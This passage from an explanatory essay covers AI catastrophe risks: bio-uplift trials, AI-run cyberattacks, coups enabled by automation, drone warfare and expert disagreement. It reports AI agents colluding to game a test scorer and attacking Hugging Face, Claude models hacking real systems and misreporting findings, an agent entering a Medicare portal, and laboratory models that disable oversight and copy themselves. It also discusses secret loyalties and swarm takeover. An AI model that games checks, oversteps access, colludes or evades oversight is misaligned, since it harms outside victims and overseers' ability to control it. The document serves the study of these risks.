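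Plans for harm were less successful. In another test of Mythos 5, five teams of three tried to develop a catastrophic biological scenario on paper. They reported moderate to high uplift for most parts of the planning, but the least for acquiring materials and producing anything, which involve physical work. Experts found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic does not describe a similar check for fatal flaws in the defensive exercise, so the difference between those plans for protecting crops and the plans for harm may be smaller than it seems.

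Anthropic treats two dangers separately. One is a model that significantly helps people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. The company can't say with confidence whether Mythos 5.1 does this, so it applies protections as if it did. The other is a model that could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 can't do this, because it has few original ideas, is poor at judging which plans are workable and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch.

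By mid-2026 nobody had published a trial measuring what happens when an expert uses AI advice in the laboratory. METR expects such trials to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed way to score original research. Researchers would also have to be more careful about what the experts learned to do.

### Novices, experts and states

Novices lack skill, and AI gives them knowledge more easily than practice. They also lack a laboratory, unless they are in a trial that provides one. But there are many novices, so even a small chance of success for each could matter if AI raised it enough.

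As an invented example, suppose 1,000 novices and ten experts attempt the same difficult project, and each novice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and each expert a 1 in 20 chance. We should expect 0.1 successes from the novices and 0.5 from the experts. If AI doubles everyone's chances, the experts account for most of the added danger. If it instead raises each novice's chance to 1 in 100 and doesn't help the experts, we should expect ten successes from the novices, who then account for all of the added danger.

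Novices are therefore the greater worry if AI replaces skill that people lack, and experts are if it multiplies skill they already have. Generalists in the crop exercises roughly matched the specialists, which looks like replacement. But the people testing Mythos 5.1 found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward, which looks more like multiplication. Both findings are about planning, and the only sizeable laboratory trial found little of either effect.

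Experts have the skill to kill large numbers of people, but few of them want to. If 131,500 people earn biology degrees in one country in a single year and biological attacks remain extremely rare, a shortage of people with basic laboratory skills can't be the main reason attacks are rare. Advice from an AI system does not obviously change whether a biologist wants to kill people.

AI could reduce the number of accomplices a malicious expert needs, which could also make it less likely that somebody reports the project. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helped most where the user knew least, where someone working alone would otherwise need a colleague. One of them warned that this might be an illusion, because people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field.

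The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that a motivated group can still fail for lack of skill. In the early 1990s it had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. Its attempts at biological attacks apparently killed nobody, but its 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. A group like this would already have willing members and a place to work, so good technical advice might help it more than it would help a lone beginner.

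States already have the skill and people they need. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. A government can train its own specialists, repeat failed experiments for years and order its workers to keep quiet. The main restraints are fear of retaliation, the risk of infecting its own population and whatever respect it has for the law. AI might save such a programme months of planning, but the programme could do the work without it.

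## What damage can AI do through computers alone?

An AI system doesn't need a body to break into a computer network, and people already build, power and repair these networks for their own purposes. Cyberattacks are therefore the hardest case for the claim that a catastrophe takes sustained physical work. AI agents can already carry them out without better robots. It is less clear whether people still choose the victims, and whether an attack confined to computers could kill many people.

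### A spying campaign with few spies

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic thinks the hackers very likely belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Veiga reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers got into a handful of these. The hackers were after information, and Anthropic reports no physical damage.

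Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, then decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, which stolen logins to use and what data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Someone who spent ten minutes on every four hours of Claude's work could supervise 24 break-ins at once.

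The 80 to 90% is Claude's share of the labour, not of the decisions. Anthropic estimated it partly from how fast the requests came in, and outsiders can't easily check it. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting logins that didn't work, so the hackers had to check everything. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it was describing the models of 2025.

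This campaign shows that a serious attack can be carried out without manual labour, though people still directed it while AI did most of the operating. It also weakens the claim that workers will refuse to help with an attack. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the hackers got it to cooperate by hiding what the work was for, as can also happen with human workers.

### Seven hundred agents attack the wrong company

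The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, began as a test. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack and had reduced their safeguards to do so, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done.

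METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending to keep each one isolated. Some had impossible tasks because the test had flaws that its designers had missed. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and over five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

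The attack was pointless even for the agents' own goals. Within hours, they had found a way to cheat. They expected the scorer to detect it because they had read a paper describing a check for that kind of cheating, but OpenAI had never implemented the check.

The agents, not people, chose Hugging Face as a target and divided up the work. While one agent was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Others deliberately risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

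Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Their decisions were far from independent, since one internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity. If one copy of a model is willing to take part in something, the others probably are too. In a large group of identical agents, it is therefore much less likely that one will refuse or reveal the plan than in a large group of people.

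The known harm was small, with nobody hurt and minimal economic damage, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). But METR did not assess how far the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

The incident was at most a brief loss of control. The agents pursued ends that nobody in charge had intended, but Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. The attack had faded by then, partly because a large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment the day before. METR doesn't know why they stopped, so we can learn little from the ending about how easily people could halt a more capable swarm. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

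### Other agents that exceeded their task

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

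In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Claude published harmful code that ran on 15 outside computers. The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic found all of them in July. The two victims Anthropic could contact had not noticed anything.

The three models involved behaved differently when they encountered signs that the targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, carried on. Mythos 5 considered that the targets might be real but decided they were not, partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026, which it took as proof of a staged environment. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Most of this looks like what Shah and colleagues call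 a mistake, where a system does harm because it has misunderstood its situation, though Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to excuse.

An OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), so it was apparently only looking for data. As far as is known, nobody was testing its hacking skills. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates the intrusion to June 18 and OpenAI's warning to the government to September 10, twelve weeks later. Three other government systems may also have been compromised, as Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack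 of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026).

Veiga mentions a similar case at Meta in August. According to Franzen, agents calling themselves OpenAI systems traded answers on a German programmers' wiki, leaving roughly 18,000 posts, and researchers linked OpenAI agents to hundreds of malicious packages uploaded to a public software library in May.

In all these incidents people started the agents, and in the hacking tests they also removed safeguards that the customer versions have. But the agents chose their own victims, for reasons as trivial as a test score or a missing statistic. None of them seems to have had harm as a goal. That is only partly reassuring, because such minor goals were enough to lead them to attack strangers.

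### Could a swarm take over the internet?

In his September essay, Amodei argues that the July agents could have caused catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He worries that in another six to twelve months, a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet by building a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller. He thinks this could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

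Amodei's estimate assumes that the swarm is more capable than the July agents but about as misaligned, and its dates assume that AI progress keeps accelerating. He describes what a swarm might be able to do but gives no probability that one will do it. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. The period he named runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

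Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied within hours that he agreed about the need to slow down. But people can agree on slowing down without accepting the forecast. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, sees existential risk as marketing for Anthropic. Anthropic does benefit from looking careful, but a forecast can be correct even when it benefits the person making it.

*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports more specific objections from security specialists. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify says that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it consists of many different networks and technologies, and that Amodei needs to explain what "take over" would mean in practice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raises the issue of cost. An ordinary botnet costs little to run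 once it has hijacked its machines, but a swarm of AI agents needs a model and a lot of computing power. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the company can monitor it and cut it off, while an open-weight model has to run on computers that somebody pays for.

Others think a swarm could do enormous damage without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, says persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. The CrowdStrike accident of July 2024 supports his claim. A faulty update from that one security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world.

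Amodei's claim about the entire internet, taken literally, is therefore the weakest part of his estimate, and the damage doesn't depend on it. Rob T. Lee's point about computing is the best objection, but it applies more to criminals than to a company's own agents, because the company already pays for the computers, as OpenAI did in July. OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time if somebody had noticed what they were doing. Anthropic took about three months to notice its first case.

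### How a computer attack could kill people

Veiga lists the disruption of food, energy and communications among the ways experts have imagined AI causing a global catastrophe, and adds that the experts disagree about how likely each one is. To kill many people this way, an attack would have to stop something they need and keep it stopped for longer than they can manage without it, which is much harder than stopping it in the first place.

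In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. The power companies' computers took far longer to repair, but the grid could run without them.

Attacking a power grid through computers takes no workers, but repairing the damage does. A labour shortage, which would hinder somebody building a weapon, therefore makes this kind of attack more harmful. After the CrowdStrike accident, technicians had to fix many of the crashed computers one at a time. A utility that has removed its manual controls, or retired the people who knew how to use them, could not recover as Ukraine did. Automation could thus make societies more vulnerable to cyberattacks even if it never produces a robot that can hurt anybody.

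Breaking machinery would do more lasting harm than switching it off, since manufacturers can take many months to replace large electrical equipment. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet caused such damage on a small scale by wrecking roughly a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. The United States and Israel reportedly created the worm and tested it on real centrifuges before using it. Learning how to damage unfamiliar machines may therefore take physical work and tacit knowledge, even if the attack itself takes neither.

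Hospitals have suffered many cyberattacks, which seem to have killed some patients, but not many. The WannaCry attack of 2017 disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, which cancelled thousands of appointments. A later study found no rise in deaths, though it described this as a crude measure of harm to patients. The health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 killed between 42 and 67 older patients. During an attack, staff can go back to pen and paper, and they can send ambulances elsewhere as long as the neighbouring hospitals are unaffected.

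Essential services and their backups depend on each other, so an attack on several at once could be much worse than the same attacks a year apart. A hospital that loses power can run on a generator, but the generator needs diesel. The fuel depot needs electricity to pump the diesel and a working payment system to sell it. Waterworks need power and chemicals, and their staff need to get to work. Nobody has seen all of these fail together across a large country for weeks, so any estimate of the death toll would be mostly guesswork.

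An AI swarm that caused a long worldwide blackout would shut down its own data centres, and a botnet can't run on machines without electricity. A system that aimed to keep running would have a reason to avoid this, though one with a narrow aim might not consider the consequences. A government at war can try to black out its enemy while keeping its own power on. A long blackout, the most destructive use of a cyberattack, therefore makes more sense for some human directors than for an AI acting for itself.

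### Which thresholds could it reach?

Computer attacks easily become very expensive. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers released in 2017, at about $10 billion. In a 2023 scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London, an attack on a major payment system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars falls between the two.

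All three figures far exceed the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53. But that threshold counts only property damage from a single incident, and much of the cost of a cyberattack is lost sales and staff time, so a court might have to decide how much of it qualifies. Money can also be a misleading measure of catastrophe. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which makes a $300 billion loss equivalent to about 23,000 deaths. But a small loss to each of several hundred million people is a different kind of event from 23,000 deaths.

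California's other threshold, death or serious injury for more than 50 people, also seems within reach. In August 2003 an accidental blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, many for a day or two. A software fault had disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room, so the operators didn't realise that their lines were failing. Researchers estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. An AI agent that caused a similar failure, on purpose or by accident, could pass the threshold without a human accomplice.

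The forecasters' threshold of a tenth of humanity is about nine million times that toll. To reach it through computers alone, an attack would have to cut off food, water or power to much of the world for so long that repair crews could not save most of the people affected. No past event has come close to this. Extinction would be harder still to cause, because the attack would also have to kill people who grow their own food and have never used the internet.

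### What is left of the labour argument

A catastrophe on the scale defined in California's law, more than fifty deaths, does not take sustained physical work. Agents can do the hacking, the machinery is already in place, and a two-day failure can kill that many people. It is still plausible that killing a tenth of humanity would take such work. The attacker would not need many workers, but the defenders have millions, who would be repairing the damage throughout.

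The conclusion that people keep the decisive choice is also somewhat weaker now. It fits the espionage campaign well. In the Hugging Face case, people made an important choice when they ran a hacking test with reduced safeguards, but none of them chose the attack. The labour argument assumes that an AI system with a harmful plan must at some point ask people for help, which gives them a chance to refuse, but the July agents didn't need to ask.

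People still controlled the computers on which the agents ran. This may be a better protection than the need for labour, since a company can switch off a thousand agents faster than a thousand workers can organise a strike. But workers can notice a suspicious job while doing it, whereas computers run whatever they are given, so somebody has to be watching. In the Anthropic and Medicare cases, the victims learned what had happened weeks or months afterwards.

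An agent that can break into computers can also reach the payrolls, delivery schedules and work orders they control. It could use these to get physical work from people who think they are following their employer's instructions. None of the agents in the 2026 incidents is known to have tried this. If one did, the human-labour bottleneck would depend more on whether people could tell they were working for a machine than on whether they would agree to.

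## What happens to the danger from rulers when they need fewer people?

Rulers depend on other people's work too. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to control the streets, officials to keep paying wages and engineers to keep the power running, and any of them can refuse. People usually cite the need for human labour as a limit on what AI can do by itself, but it has also limited what leaders can do with an army or a state. Machines that replace workers would weaken both limits.

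Power concentration means a small group uses AI to gain or keep control of a state or society without the usual checks. It counts as misuse because the AI pursues goals that the people directing it chose. It might kill few people at first. Whether it becomes a catastrophe, meaning mass death, depends on what the new rulers do and whether anyone can still stop them.

### How refusal ended a coup in Berlin

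On 13 March 1920 several thousand soldiers marched into Berlin, and a right-wing civil servant called Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor of Germany. The elected government had asked the army to defend it, but most of the generals would not order their men to fire on other soldiers, so the ministers fled. Kapp could not govern and gave up after four days, because senior officials ignored his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and about 12 million workers joined a general strike.

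The republic nearly fell because the generals refused to fight for it, and it survived because officials and strikers refused to work for Kapp. An army of machines built to obey the law might have defended the government on the first day. Even if the machines had been built to obey Kapp, the officials and strikers would still have left him without money or electricity.

Refusal also fails often. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and about as many failed attempts. People have carried out atrocious orders even when they could have declined. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland offered to excuse men who felt unable to shoot Jewish civilians. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of roughly 500 men accepted at first, and the battalion killed about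 1,500 people that day.

Rulers have killed millions of people without any automation, so human staff are an unreliable check on them, though still better than no check at all.

### A coup without supporters

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. They have in mind AI systems far beyond today's, which would outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers. They note that many researchers and industry leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years.

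Their main concern is that a leader could have an AI workforce built to obey him, whereas he has to earn the loyalty of human soldiers and can lose it. He might not need to hide this. The head of state is often formally the commander of the armed forces, so he has a legitimate reason to want military systems to follow his orders. In a crisis, the designers might deploy these systems without settling what the systems should do when an order conflicts with the law.

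AI systems could also have secret loyalties, seeming to serve the army or ministry that bought them while serving, for example, the head of the company that made them. At present this would take a lot of technical work, and somebody would probably notice. If AI systems did the research, an executive could have them build the loyalty into the next generation without telling any employee, and each generation could pass it on. Researchers have already trained AI systems to deceive users about their intentions, though Davidson and colleagues describe this deception as basic and easy to discover.

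The third concern is that a few people could have much better AI than everyone else. They might keep the most capable systems to themselves, citing security, and use them to plan, persuade and hack while their opponents had only weaker ones.

A plotter could use these advantages to command automated forces directly, hack into them or secretly build new ones. The first two require the military to have already deployed such forces. Building a new force in secret would require AI that could do most of the design and manufacturing, since a human workforce would probably give the project away. AI could also help with older methods, such as a president gradually taking powers from courts and parliament. It could supply propaganda, find legal loopholes and replace officials who object. These uses don't require robots, so they could happen sooner.

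Staff who are easy to replace are a weaker check on a ruler even while they still have their jobs. Kapp needed the central bank because he could not create another one in four days. If a ruler has software that can do an official's work, the official's resignation does the ruler very little harm, and the official knows it. AI could also make refusal harder to organise. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that facial recognition allows video surveillance on a previously impossible scale, and that states could use AI to identify protesters. States could presumably watch their own officers in the same way.

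Office workers may lose this leverage well before electricians do. Davidson and colleagues expect that AI workers could make strikes ineffective, but this would require machines that can run and repair power stations. If Timothy B. Lee is right that such machines are decades away, a modern coup leader like Kapp might overcome resistance from officials but still be defeated by strikers.

But seizing power takes far fewer machines than replacing a workforce. According to Davidson and colleagues, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so a few thousand machines might be enough to take a capital. Ajeya Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI would need millions.

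### Why both risks rise together

Rulers need people for physical work that robots do badly, and so would a rogue AI. Progress in robotics therefore increases both risks, and its pace doesn't show which is larger.

Automation may not increase the risks from rulers and from rogue AI at the same speed. A head of state already has tax revenue, an army and legal authority, and needs machines only to replace the people who are likely to refuse orders. A rogue AI starts with no revenue, army or legal authority, so the first stages of automation would probably help rulers more.

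But an AI system that ran a ruler's army would share those advantages. Davidson and colleagues think people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI systems that are obviously disloyal, but that a plotter might unknowingly use systems that were only pretending to be loyal. If the coup succeeded, those systems could then take power for themselves.

A reader made a similar argument in a comment on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups*. Somebody who attempts such a coup has to trust AI systems to seize power and can't easily use people to control them, so the attempt would make it very easy for disloyal systems to take over. The reader granted that if AI systems conquered a country on someone's orders and then handed it over, that would be evidence that they did what they were told, and could make us less worried about AI's own goals.

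The two risks can be linked in this way without anyone planning a coup. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues that AI systems would have a better chance of gathering the resources to disempower people if companies had already given them crucial roles in the economy.

Better alignment can reduce the risk from AI systems while increasing the risk from the people directing them, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argued. For example, a country that automated its army with perfectly obedient machines would have more to fear from whoever commanded them.

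### Do institutions serve people because they need their work?

People could also lose power without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and institutions need human work and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed people.

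They give the example of buying a cup of coffee. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, and customers can pay for it mainly because they earn money by doing useful work. Workers' pay has made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work, workers would earn a much smaller share of the money, and companies would have less reason to make what they want. Similarly, a government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

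Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay prosperous but lose their influence over a growing economy that increasingly serves AI systems. In the more severe one, which they think could plausibly lead to extinction, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks rich. Neither outcome requires an AI system to seek power, so both resemble the "passive" loss of control that the *International AI Safety Report* sets aside.

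Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed this happening, the usual ways of stopping it would weaken at the same time. Voters might want laws to protect human jobs, but companies that profited from replacing workers could spend their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion. Firms and governments that kept people in charge would also risk losing to competitors that did not.

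A stronger objection is that how well institutions treat people often has little to do with how much those institutions need their work. Slave owners depended heavily on the people they enslaved, which made the owners more determined to keep them enslaved. Pensioners do little paid work, but many democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy even though its government receives an enormous income from oil and gas. Political rights and organisation may therefore protect people better than their usefulness does.

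These cases are less reassuring than they seem, because human work still mattered in all of them. Enslaved people could at least impose losses on the owners who needed them by slowing down, sabotaging the work or running away. Pensioners rely on younger people to run the elections and pay the pensions. Davidson and colleagues cite the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live on natural resources rather than citizens' taxes to become less accountable. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, suggests that people can keep rights they already have when the state no longer needs their taxes. But Norway still needs its people to run its schools, courts and army, so it is much weaker evidence that people could keep their rights if the state did not need their work at all. It is also much weaker evidence that people without such rights could win them.

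### How many people does a drone war need?

The war in Ukraine shows how far machines have replaced soldiers. Ukraine has fewer troops than Russia, and machines increasingly hold its front line, as Livingstone reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026). But people still have to operate the machines. Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем* (2026) put Ukraine's dedicated drone forces at 2.5% of its military personnel and credited them with 35% of the hits on enemy targets. The drone forces would number about 22,000 people if the armed forces are still about as large as the 880,000 that President Zelensky reported in January 2025.

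By these figures, the average member of the drone forces accounts for about 21 times as many hits as the average person in the rest of the military: (35 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (65 ÷ 97.5) = 21. This overstates the drone forces' advantage, because the rest of the military includes medics, cooks and drivers, some of whom support the drone crews, and because the 22,000 exclude the factory workers who build the drones. Wartime counts of hits are also hard to check.

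More drones have so far meant more jobs for drone crews. *Second drone brigade in two months* (Stanovych, 2026) cites unofficial sources who said that Ukraine was recruiting in September 2026 for its second new drone brigade of the year. To use forces like these, a ruler would have to persuade thousands of people to cooperate.

Even so, a leader doesn't need fully autonomous weapons to benefit. Suppose 100 drone operators could do a job that used to take 2,000 soldiers. The leader would have to find only the 100 most loyal people, and the other 1,900 would lose their chance to refuse. Replacing soldiers with drones works better for destroying targets than for running a country, because drones can't search a ministry or make a central bank pay out money.

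Drones that choose and attack targets without a human operator would replace more of these people. Activists say that armed forces have used such weapons in a few cases but have not deployed them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to work out possible rules on autonomous weapons by 2028. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement left the question open, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Any one of the 128 member states can block a decision.

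Before the meeting, seven countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Such rules are mainly meant to protect people in wars, but keeping a person in control of each weapon would also mean someone could refuse to fire it at fellow citizens. A leader planning a coup would probably ignore a treaty, but the treaty could still help if it had already stopped the army from buying weapons that needed no operators.

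The United States is reorganising its forces around drones and robots. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. The officials in charge aim to have it operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new command needs authorisation from Congress, but the officials wrote in their memo of 30 November that if Congress doesn't pass the legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

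The army would still have soldiers under this plan, which includes new career paths for people who specialise in robotics. Hegseth also wants to move decisions and money closer to front-line units. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Whether the new command would come close to that limit depends on how autonomous its machines are and who can order them to fire, since an officer who only buys drones for other units has much less power than one who commands them all.

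### Would armed forces and rivals adapt?

Generals, courts, competing companies and foreign governments would respond if somebody began to gain an overwhelming advantage. Battlefield technology in Ukraine changes every few months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. Russia is expanding its own drone forces (Militarnyi, *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces*, 2026). Hegseth has concluded that no single type of drone wins a war and that armies need to be able to adapt.

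But Russia and Ukraine have had years to adapt to each other, and each expects the other to attack. Kapp's coup, by contrast, lasted four days. If the wrong person suddenly took control of an army's machines, the army might have no time to develop a defence, so it would need one in place beforehand.

Foreign rivals also give limited protection against a domestic coup. A country that keeps up with its neighbour's drones may deter an invasion, but this doesn't help citizens whose own government turns the drones on them. Military competition between countries can even make those citizens' position worse. Ukraine's military warns that it needs faster innovation, including AI and autonomous systems, to survive. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious about automation at first, but think this kind of competition could push them to deploy systems too quickly.

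Rivals inside the country would be more useful. If several companies, agencies and military units had AI of similar quality, each could watch the others, and a small group would struggle to take over. Davidson and colleagues agree, but fear that rising costs, government centralisation and AI that speeds up its own development will leave fewer rivals. They noted in April 2025 that only three companies had ever led the rankings on one difficult science test.

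Adaptation can be worthwhile even if it wouldn't stop a determined dictator. Davidson and colleagues suspect that many people who might seize power would try only if an easy chance arose. A general who has to win over three other commanders, each with machines from a different supplier, may never try.

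## How do experts and forecasters compare the two risks?

Nobody appears to have published a forecast that compares misuse with loss of control using the same death toll and time period. Experts argue about which is worse, and some have estimated the risk of one or the other, but their estimates cover very different events.

### What podcast guests argue about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison, though it studies people's reasons rather than the probabilities they assign. The paper was first published in December 2025 and has been revised since. It uses 491 of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast features long interviews with scientists, AI company founders and others.

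The researchers used language models to summarise what each guest had said about the risks of AI, then to break each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. Two models did this separately and a third combined their answers. They sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about causes and value judgements. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. That check did not cover the next step, in which the models compared the arguments with each other.

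The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones from other speakers and looked for "root" disagreements, those that did not depend on another disagreement. About 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. Guests stated many facts, but their opponents seldom disputed them.

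The disagreement between Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, is typical. Both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and good AI systems to protect people from bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and he argues that nobody gets a second chance after an existential disaster.

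Koçak and colleagues found eight speakers on the optimistic side who argued that the danger is human misuse rather than AI acting on its own, because AI systems are tools without a will. The pessimists' leading argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity. Pessimists also worried about people. Seven speakers feared that a few organisations or states would use AI for authoritarian control, and three feared that malicious people would use it to cause a catastrophe.

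Both sides therefore expect people to do harm with AI. The optimists treat this as a reason to worry less about autonomous AI, while the pessimists count it as an additional risk. The optimists' conclusion follows only if AI systems are tools without a will of their own, and the agents that chose to attack Hugging Face are evidence against that premise.

These counts are not a poll of experts. Fridman chose the guests, and some spoke years before AI agents existed. "Optimistic" refers only to existential risk, so someone who expects terrible attacks that humanity survives could count as an optimist.

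### How good is the evidence for each?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses malicious use and loss of control separately and doesn't rank them. It describes the evidence as uneven. Some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, are well documented, while the case for others rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

The evidence for misuse is strongest for its less deadly forms. Criminals use AI for scams and blackmail, and state-linked hackers use it in attacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. For biological weapons, there is good evidence of what models know but much less of what people could do with that knowledge. One model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, but studies of whether models help people in practice gave mixed results. Researchers usually have to use harmless substitute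 tasks, because a realistic study might break the law or spread dangerous information, and governments keep much of the relevant data secret.

When the report appeared in February, the evidence for loss of control came mainly from laboratories. Researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. In at least one experiment, a model copied files it had been led to treat as its own to a new server. Models that behaved like this usually failed in basic ways or got caught. The report concluded that nobody could yet tell whether such behaviour would develop into a real loss of control.

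Seven months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 experts, examined the Hugging Face attack. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now occurred together in a real system. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Two days later, Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the February report and co-chairs the panel, called the threat unprecedented in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* and said that companies admit the risk of catastrophe but offer no convincing technical solution.

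This change is partly due to the panel's definition, which covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system and is much easier to meet than the February report's. The evidence has also changed, because the July agents operated outside the laboratory and had a real victim. But neither risk has yet produced a disaster that would show how many people it could kill.

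### Estimates of epidemics

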